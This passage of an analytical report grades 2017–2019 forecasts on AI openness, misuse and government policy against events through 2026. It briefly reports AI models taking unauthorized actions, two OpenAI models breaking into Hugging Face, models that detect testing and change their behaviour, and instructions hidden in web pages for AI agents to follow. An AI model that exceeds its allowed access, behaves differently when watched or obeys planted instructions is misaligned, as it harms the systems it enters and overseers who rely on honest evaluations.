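Anthropic provides the best evidence for the safety explanation. In 2023 it wrote that it had generally not published its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. But such secrecy also protects a company's products, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Whittlestone and Ovadya foresaw this problem in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019). They wanted independent procedures for publication decisions, partly so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, but no such procedure governs the leading developers.

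By 2026 OpenAI's emphasis had moved from sharing research to selling access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company wanted to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but the document doesn't mention publishing research. The other half of the charter's forecast has been more accurate, since the leading companies regularly publish safety reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures in late 2026 on how well their models predict text.

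OpenAI deserves only modest credit for the forecast because it was predicting its own behavior. Hogarth was predicting what others would do, but he relied heavily on OpenAI's charter. Both correctly predicted the direction of change but assumed too generous a motive for it.

### Why hiring did not keep them open

Bostrom had, however, identified an incentive for laboratories to stay open. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations with colleagues and future employers, and the most capable young researchers have the most to gain. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to avoid trade secrecy, even if it cares nothing for the public good. He did not forecast that this incentive would prevail.

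Researchers' wish to publish did not keep the leading laboratories open. The laboratories kept hiring while they published less, and money was one substitute for publication. In 2025 Meta was reportedly offering a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Having helped build a famous model probably also became proof of skill, so researchers no longer needed papers to show it.

Two other incentives Bostrom described explain later behavior better. He noted that a software firm might give away its product to sell services around it, and that an inventor often has a short monopoly before anyone can copy the invention. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did something like both with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company began selling access on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4. Moonshot was the only source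 of the model for twelve days, and afterwards it could still sell access to customers who didn't want to run the model themselves.

### How far open models trail

Bostrom's main argument starts from the premise that openness equalizes access to algorithms. More developers would then have AI close to the best, which would tighten the race. The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough test of this.

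Most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones take an open model's score and find how much earlier a closed model first reached it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI used its own capabilities index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla also estimated the lag from data on the length of tasks models can complete.

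| Measure | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index, earlier average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| The same index, as of September 2026 | About 4 months | Mozilla, citing Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo | Raschka |
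| Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The gap was wider a few years ago. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, combined four tests into one score, with the best result of each period set to 100. Meta's open model Llama 2, from 2023, scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier.

Comparing open-weight and closed models on a single day can mislead. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and Willison noted that no open-weight model had ranked so high relative to the frontier before. Seventeen days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

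It is unclear whether open models will close the gap. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, because

2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

If both rates continued, open models would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075, doublings a month and make up the 0.8 doublings in roughly 11 months. But developers who are behind can advance quickly by copying proven methods, and they lose that advantage once they catch up.

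According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models will be catching up with closed ones indefinitely, because closed models keep "unlocking even more valuable tasks" while open ones make the older tasks cheap. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the gap could widen if closed laboratories can train their models directly on user feedback. That would revive the loop between customers and data that Dafoe described in 2018, which had mattered less than he expected.

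The gap shows that many developers can get close to the best, but not that openness is the main cause. The leading closed companies are even closer to each other, though they share neither weights nor current methods. Older openness explains part of this, since they all build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change employers, as Bostrom mentioned. Earlier publication thus brought in many competitors, and they stayed close to each other after publishing slowed.

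### Whether the leader can still slow down

Bostrom's next premise is that the leader in a tight race can't pause. He imagined a developer that has a working AI but needs six more months to design and test its controls. Taking that time might mean losing the lead to someone less careful.

Most of the measured gaps are shorter than his six months, though the gap for hacking ability is six to seven. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, and even Ergo, at 177 days, was just under six months. A leader that stopped for half a year could expect open models to match most of its current abilities before it resumed. Closed rivals would catch up much sooner. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and by November 17 Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it.

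For a single company considering a pause, open models are a secondary problem. They would matter much more if the leading American companies agreed to pause together, as Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits might one day require. The length of that pause would depend on how quickly open-weight developers outside the agreement caught up. Those developers might slow down too, since they would have no stronger model to learn from, but the companies couldn't count on that.

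These lags overstate the pressure in one respect, because they compare released models and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. A company with a stronger unreleased model can delay its launch to do safety work without falling behind in public.

Events have partly supported the premise. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026 to investigate their models' unauthorized actions, so short pauses are possible. But when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, it said that others would carry on, which is the reason Bostrom would have predicted.

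He made a similar argument about safety measures that make AI worse at its job. A leader in a close race could not use a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one without losing its lead. Developers have accepted much smaller handicaps. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so some customers got worse answers. Fable 5 was still ahead of every open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index in September. No developer has yet had to choose between a large loss of performance and a serious danger, which is the case Bostrom was worried about.

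### Whether openness prevents domination

Bostrom also saw an advantage in openness, which would put more competitors near the front and make any one developer less likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk had given this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and Bostrom quoted him as saying that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI."

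No group has come to dominate, but one outcome can't confirm a claim about probabilities. Open weights do give people AI that no company can withdraw. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a Māori-language broadcaster that builds its own speech models because no commercial market would pay for them. But a few companies still control the most capable models, and ownership of the world's compute is more concentrated than Bostrom thought.

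His argument about governments has held up better. He thought openness about science and code would make it harder for a state to take over AI, because the state would have less to seize. In June 2026, export controls shut down two closed Anthropic models, but they could not have recalled weights that people around the world had already downloaded. That may be why open weights alarm some officials. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning them that summer and decided against it.

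Bostrom doubted that having many AI systems would make them safe. Systems built from the same template might all contain the same flaw, and openness makes shared templates more likely. Developers who train on a stronger model's answers may copy its faults along with its skills, though nobody has yet shown this to be a serious problem.

He also saw that a laboratory could be open early and closed later, which would bring the benefits of openness without making the final race closer. But a laboratory that can stop being open has not committed itself to sharing later work. OpenAI's history fits this. Openness was part of its name, yet within five years of publishing its charter it was withholding basic facts about its best model. Anyone who supported OpenAI in 2016 because it would share advanced AI with everyone was relying on a commitment that did not bind it.

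### The 2018 forecasts of misuse

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, including Dafoe, Scharre and OpenAI's Jack Clark, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, or by early 2023. They expected AI to expand existing threats by doing work that had needed skilled people, which would let more attackers reach more targets. They also expected it to make some new attacks possible, and to make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

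By early 2023 there were examples of malicious uses of AI, but not a large number. In 2019 fraudsters obtained about $243,000 from a British energy company by imitating an executive's voice, and the company's insurer believed they had used AI. In March 2022 a crude fake video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender appeared and fooled few people.

Much stronger evidence came on November 24, 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. Their methods were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency thought good security practice would have stopped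 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

This closely matches the first of the three expected changes, and for the reason given, since AI made an old kind of attack cheaper. It supports the second less. Some new attacks exist, such as hiding instructions in a web page for an AI agent to follow, but the agency did not find that they caused the 2026 wave. It is unknown whether attacks have become harder to trace.

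Brundage and his colleagues gave a date only for the technology, so a late wave of attacks doesn't refute them. But officials who read "five years" in 2018 would have expected serious trouble by 2023, about three and a half years before it came.

The agency's findings also complicate the argument that openness causes misuse. Attackers used open models, as critics of openness had feared, but they also gained access to closed ones, so keeping weights secret was at best a partial defense.

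### GPT-2 and the review of it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because of concerns about misuse. The announcement listed harmful uses that OpenAI could "imagine": misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November.

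The decision started a discussion that some AI researchers welcomed, but Whittlestone and Ovadya reported that many prominent researchers were openly critical, and one suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the decision five years on in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He also wrote that what OpenAI had seen as "imminent and significant" was further away and, up to then, less serious than it had thought.

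He also found mistakes in OpenAI's reasoning. It had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, though few organizations had that much skill and money. Misuse spread only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. By 2024, the most disruptive use was producing low-quality content to earn money online, which OpenAI had not listed. OpenAI had also tested only part of its case, comparing synthetic news articles with real ones but running no experiment on impersonation.

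Clark suspected that GPT-2's slow release had backfired. Other groups quickly built and published similar models, including Salesforce's CTRL, and he thought fewer would have bothered if OpenAI had released GPT-2 normally. That is a guess about their motives, and some would surely have built such models anyway, because GPT-2 had shown that the method worked.

His argument about cost is stronger. He put the price of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, after doubling both estimates to be safe. That is a 200-fold fall in five years, or about 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of copying the model would have more than halved during the nine months of the staged release. He concluded that you "cannot control a technology" that gets so cheap so fast.

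That is true of any fixed level of ability, but the cost of leading has risen, by about 90-fold at Anthropic in three years. A restriction on the best models can therefore hold for a while. The disagreement is about whether a delay is useful. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that computer security experts often delay publishing a flaw so that others have time to fix it. A delay does little good, though, if nobody uses the time to prepare.

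Altman reached a similar conclusion in 2026, calling the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but crediting that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. This lesson suits him because his company earns its money by releasing models. Clark's criticism is more persuasive because he was criticizing his own work. Neither man's view shows that caution was unreasonable in 2019, when nobody knew what the model would do, since a precaution against an unlikely harm can be sensible even if the harm never comes.

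Clark's view of severity is now out of date. He wrote in June 2024 that the internet "still has integrity", more than two years before the rise in attacks that the British agency reported.

### Two restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them in practice. On June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, for general use.

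Anthropic had better evidence for its decision than OpenAI had in 2019, because the dangerous skill already existed and outsiders could check it. The restriction also had a definite purpose, to let defenders work first. If, as Barry estimated, open models trail by six or seven months in hacking, defenders have about that long before anyone can download a comparable model.

Moonshot let anyone have its model but limited what went into its training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so the new one lost only about a sixth of its improvement. Most of the skill evidently came from general ability in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot also can't stop others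 from putting the material back, since anyone can download the weights and train the model further.

The two cases illustrate Whittlestone and Ovadya's point that laboratories have many options besides publishing everything or nothing. A laboratory can choose what to release, when, and to whom.

They also raised the main objection to restriction, that it could give "a few wealthy research groups and nations" disproportionate control over AI. Project Glasswing is a mild example. Anthropic decided which organizations could protect themselves with its best model, and those outside the program had no say. The advantage lasted only about two months, but the next company to withhold a model may choose its partners for commercial reasons. Biology and computer security have established bodies that classify dangerous research or manage disclosure, while AI developers still mostly make these decisions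 themselves.

Hogarth made a related prediction that if laboratories "go dark", the largest and most established companies and states could benefit. Anthropic's rise is evidence against the "established" part, because it overtook older companies while publishing declined. But it used enormous sums of money, so the advantage of size has held.

### Claims table

The two premises of Bostrom's main argument have separate rows because they received different grades.

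| Claim | Author and year | Kind of reasoning | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security concerns will reduce OpenAI's publishing | OpenAI, 2018 | Reliance on a stated plan | Held | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: competition mattered at least as much |
| Researchers will stop sharing certain key research, so as not to help malicious actors | Hogarth, 2018 | Reliance on a stated plan | Held | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: the reasons were often commercial |
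| Hiring gives laboratories a reason to stay open | Bostrom, 2017 | Argument from incentives | Ungradeable: he did not forecast the outcome | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
| Openness gives more developers near-leading AI and tightens the race | Bostrom, 2017 | Argument from incentives | Held: open models trail by months | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: closed rivals are as close without sharing |
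| In a tight race the leader can't pause or accept weaker but safer AI | Bostrom, 2017 | Argument from incentives | Partly held: short pauses and small handicaps only | Ungradeable: no date | Held: Anthropic cited rivals when it dropped its promise to pause |
| Openness lowers the chance that a small group dominates | Bostrom, 2017 | Argument from incentives | Ungradeable: nobody can observe the chance | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
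| AI will expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper | Brundage and co-authors, 2018 | Expert judgment | Held | Partly held: examples within five years, scale later | Held |
| AI will make new kinds of attack possible | Brundage and co-authors, 2018 | Expert judgment | Partly held: a few, but not behind the 2026 wave | Partly held | Ungradeable: too few cases |
| People will use models like GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | OpenAI, 2019, as Clark explained its view | Expert judgment | Held, with stronger models | Failed: OpenAI thought it imminent | Partly held: ease of use and money mattered more than skilled attackers |
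| Restricted release could concentrate power | Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019 | Argument from incentives | Ungradeable: "could" | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
| If laboratories go dark, the largest and most established players could benefit | Hogarth, 2018 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Ungradeable: "could", though size has helped and age has not | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |

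## Whether governments would develop mature AI policy

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, no law required it to, and no official had a say in the decision. Governments had plans for AI by then but hardly any rules. By December 2026, the European Union could inspect AI models and fine their developers, and California and New York had passed safety laws for the most advanced systems, but the American president was telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed strong regulation.

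### Five signs of maturity

A mature policy field, such as aviation safety, has binding law, an agency with staff and powers, enforcement, agreed measurements, and research that officials use. AI policy had almost none of these in 2018.

| Sign | 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | National plans and voluntary principles | EU AI Act partly in force; laws in South Korea, California and New York |
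| Agency with staff and powers | No AI regulator | EU AI Office can demand information, test models and impose fines; Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but can't compel developers |
| Enforcement | None | Formal questions to developers since August |
| Agreed measurement | Scores on games and research benchmarks | One official EU standard, and no agreed test of how dangerous a model is |
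| Research that officials use | Almost a dozen people at Dafoe's center and a few groups elsewhere | Expert panels and government testing teams |

Governments have hired some of the people who wrote the early literature. In 2023 Britain put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, a co-author of the GovAI report on policy levers, became the institute's chief technology officer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric in 2018, now chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU on its AI law, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026). These appointments show that officials wanted the field's advice, but not how often they followed it.

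Policy is more mature where AI is part of something governments already regulated. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and it can recall them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI and gave the agency the top grade for accountability, though the ratings are one person's judgment. Rost wrote in April that companies' voluntary commitments were "the actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable models.

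Measurement has improved least. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior, so even an agreed-upon test might not show how a model acts in ordinary use.

### From principles to law

In January 2017, AI researchers and executives met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed on 23 nonbinding principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

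Governments were mostly making spending plans. *A Good Year for Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 2018) described 2017 as the year countries began putting AI at the heart of their plans. South Korea had promised $863 million over five years in 2016, partly in response to AlphaGo, and Hogarth reported that it raised the plan to $2.2 billion in May 2018. France promised €1.5 billion over four years, and the European Commission wanted €20 billion invested by 2020. In 2019 dozens of countries endorsed AI principles drawn up at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the principles were voluntary.

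The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law, in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, before the Act became law in 2024. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026.

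### Europe's changing timetable

The EU planned to phase in the AI Act over three years, but changed several dates in June 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
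| Labels on output from AI systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems sold on their own | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an official EU standard can presume that they comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published the first standard, on how providers manage quality, in October 2026. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

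The rules for those models took effect on time. Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that on August 2 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler treats the requests as a sign of active enforcement.

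Safety incidents soon tested the new powers. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By mid-October Euronews had covered incidents at the laboratories in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and by late November the Commission had questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

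The fines may not worry a fast-growing company much. The limit is 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $135 million, little more than the company was spending on compute each day. The limit will be much higher in 2027 because revenue has grown so fast. Losing access to the European market would be a more serious threat.

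### Federal orders and state laws

American presidents have mostly made AI policy by executive order, and these orders are easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on safety reports within 15 months.

States passed laws in the meantime. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring, then postponed it before it took effect. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law in December. That month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to drop a proposed ban on enforcing those laws.

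In the fall of 2026, Trump's tone changed much more than his position on regulation. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

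### Summits and the Manchester Compact

International agreements have stayed mostly voluntary. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it mainly covers human rights and democracy.

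In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 interview, Dafoe explained why agreement would be difficult by comparing AI with the American plan of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Some steps in making nuclear fuel were identifiably dangerous in themselves, and inspectors could watch those sites. AI has no such clear division between safe and dangerous work, because a powerful system built for one task can often do a harmful one. It is also far more valuable economically than nuclear energy, so countries have more to lose by limiting it. Both points describe the obstacles in 2026 well. Dafoe blamed Stalin for the nuclear plan's failure and did not think it proved that such control was impossible.

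On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most ambitious recent proposal, that countries agree humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Uuk reported that Brussels was also considering a global deal after the American midterm elections. Trump's opposition to robust regulation makes a binding agreement unlikely while he is in office, though countries might still agree on a set of principles.

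### Has policy matured or stalled?

Critics who think policy has stalled can point to Europe's delays. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the June changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for enforcement. Britain still has no AI law. A parliamentary committee called for one in September, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles first. US policy has gone backward since Biden's order.

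Among the critics, Raposo thinks the EU asks too much of high-risk systems and should have relaxed the rules themselves, while the civil society groups Uuk mentions want full enforcement. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (2026).

The delays mainly affect uses such as screening job applicants. The late-2010s writers cared most about very capable models, and Europe has kept to its timetable for those models. The rules also apply to American companies that sell in Europe. European law on advanced AI has matured a good deal, though its enforcement has matured only a little. American federal policy has reversed, which matters more than it would elsewhere because the leading developers are all American.

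### Hogarth's claim about government priorities

Hogarth predicted that AI policy "will become the single most important area of government policy". He reasoned that AI would affect every part of the economy and the armed forces, and that the resulting instability would force governments to act.

He was writing about governments, so their budgets and leaders' decisions are better evidence than polls of voters' priorities. The Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems and AI was about 0.2 percent of federal spending. But rules cost little, so a government could make AI its top priority without spending much, and leaders' agendas are a fairer test than budgets.

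AI has moved far up governments' agendas. Burnham is to chair a new Cabinet committee on it, and Trump has set up a task force under the director of national intelligence. But leaders still compromise on AI policy when it conflicts with other goals. Trump relaxed chip controls in return for revenue, and the EU delayed AI rules partly to reduce the burden on business. Neither would probably have done so if AI policy had been their top priority.

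Hogarth's claim has partly held. AI has become a major subject for heads of government, but not yet the most important one. Hogarth gave no date, so the claim could still come true.

### Public opinion and quick laws

Dafoe observed in 2018 that public opinion had been a powerful force in technology policy, not just a reflection of what elites wanted. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade Americans that the launch was not significant, but within months public alarm had helped produce a new research agency, ARPA. Dafoe also mentioned bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy. He then asked what public reactions might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation".

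Americans were already cautious about AI. In a survey that Baobao Zhang and Dafoe ran in 2018, 82 percent said people should manage AI or robots carefully. ChatGPT made many of them more worried. The Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the following summer and was still 50 percent in 2025.

The quickest laws have followed scandals. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made sexual images of real people without their consent. In May the EU agreed to ban AI systems that do this, and the ban took effect on December 2. By contrast, the high-risk rules the Commission proposed in 2021 will not fully apply until 2028. The United States has no general law on AI safety, but in 2025 it passed a law against publishing such images, including AI fakes. South Korea's funding after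 AlphaGo is an earlier example of a government reacting to an event.

These laws were reactive but not obviously excessive, and elites did not resist them. A better match for Sputnik would be a rule that a government adopted against its own wishes because voters demanded it. The 99 to 1 Senate vote comes closest, since Trump and several large AI companies wanted to stop states from regulating AI. But governors and state attorneys general had also objected to that, so public pressure was not the only cause. Dafoe stated a lesson from history and asked questions about the future, so neither can be graded as a forecast.

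### The fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argued that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm gets them moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

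Yudkowsky predicted that AI would have no such alarm, and that short of a running AGI there would be "no unmistakable sign" that everyone agreed on. He cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew, and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and produced one three years later. Yudkowsky thought that if the people closest to a breakthrough could not see it coming, any warning sign would remain open to dispute.

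ChatGPT, released in November 2022, raised public awareness of AI and concern about it. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months, but none did.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This made the worry far more respectable, and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park followed within six months. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the fear, and many researchers thought it distracted from present harms.

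The surge of attention in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, was even larger. Six days later Trump made his "hoax" remark. In November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The two heads of government publicly drew opposite conclusions from much the same events, which is close to what Yudkowsky described.

His claim has therefore held so far, but it was easy to satisfy, because very few dangers produce a sign on which everyone agrees. Grace (2021) restated the claim as one about common knowledge that alarm is "socially acceptable instead of embarrassing". That version has held up less well. By 2026 a prime minister, several heads of laboratories and many of their employees had voiced serious alarm, and few people found it embarrassing. Such concern became socially acceptable gradually, through a series of disputed events rather than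 a single alarm.

Yudkowsky also wrote that any general panic would come by coincidence, perhaps from a Hollywood film, and would concern "relatively trivial dangers". If September 2026 counts as a panic, he was wrong on both points, because a researcher's warning about extinction caused it. He also described a scenario in which skeptics would still be noting that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. AI now does both, but he had said he made the scenario up to be concrete.

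His forecast covers the period before AGI arrives, and people disagree about whether it has arrived. If the models of 2026 already qualify, that period is over.

### When the field could give advice

Some early writers thought the field was too young to recommend policies. Carrick Flynn, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy program, wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) that policy work was "mostly stalled" until researchers had worked out the basic strategic questions. He reported a wide consensus against proposing concrete policy too early, "aside from a few robust recommendations". His reason was that laws are hard to reverse, since a legislature that has just passed one will rarely pass its opposite.

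His examples of unanswered questions included whether copyright and patent law for AI should be tighter, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, how to regulate autonomous weapons, and whether developers should be liable for accidents even when they were not at fault. Most remain open. Formal UN talks on autonomous weapons began in November 2017, but the Pentagon and Anthropic were still in dispute over the subject in 2026. The European Commission proposed an AI liability law in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

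Governments acted before researchers had answered the big questions. The Commission's proposal came less than four years after the post. The field caught up around 2023, when researchers from GovAI and elsewhere proposed safety standards, reporting duties and ways to enforce them for the most capable models. Biden's order that October included a reporting duty. Such measures are useful under many different strategies, so they fit Flynn's exception for robust recommendations. He was right that the big questions would take years, but he underestimated how much governments could do without settling them.

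Flynn's argument about reversing laws has held only in part. Trump quickly undid Biden's executive order on AI, but the EU found it easier to move the dates in its AI law than to change the substance. Raposo complains about this, and Flynn would have expected it.

Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". Other career advice from the period has also become dated. An undated guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, tells newcomers to spend their first years learning "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". The careers organization 80,000 Hours now warns that its old *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* is probably outdated.

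Dafoe was right about the field's growth. He told Wiblin and Harris that it would probably have a much more substantial research community in two years. Georgetown's center opened within a year of the interview's publication, with $55 million in funding, mostly from Open Philanthropy.

### Claims table

Yudkowsky's forecast and his remark about panic have separate rows because the second could fail while the first held.

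| Claim | Author and year | Kind of reasoning | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy will become the single most important area of government policy | Hogarth, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Partly held: a major subject for leaders, but not the first | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: economic and military stakes mattered, and so did accidents and scandals |
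| Public opinion can force technology policy against elite wishes | Dafoe, 2018 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Ungradeable: "can", and no clear AI case yet | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
| Public reactions may produce overly reactive rules | Dafoe, 2018 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Ungradeable: a question, though scandals did produce quick laws | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
| No event short of AGI will make concern common knowledge | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Held so far | Not yet due, unless AGI has arrived | Partly held: the signs stayed disputed, but alarm became respectable |
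| Any general panic will be a coincidence and concern trivial dangers | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Expert judgment | Failed, if September 2026 counts as a panic | Ungradeable: no date | Failed: a researcher's warning set it off |
| Much concrete policy work must wait for answers to strategic questions | Flynn, 2017 | Expert judgment | Failed: governments passed laws with most questions open | Ungradeable: no date | Partly held: the EU's law proved hard to change in substance, Biden's order easy to revoke |
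| AI strategy will probably have a much larger research community in two years | Dafoe, 2018 | Expert judgment | Held | Held | Ungradeable: no single reason given |

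## Which kinds of reasoning predicted best

Claims that extended a measured trend have the steadiest record in the six claims tables, though most of them predicted only that something already happening would continue. Analogies with earlier technologies score slightly higher on the simplest count but fall to last if a grader reads a few doubtful claims differently. The differences between kinds of reasoning are small, and each score is based on only five to twelve graded claims.

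### The combined tally

The tables contain 53 claims, not counting those in the 2021 report on policy levers. Each group of three numbers in the tally below shows how many claims held, partly held and failed. The rest could not be graded or were not yet due. Where a table gives a mixed grade, the tally uses the part that events could settle, so Schmidt's forecast that China would pull ahead unless America acted counts as failed.

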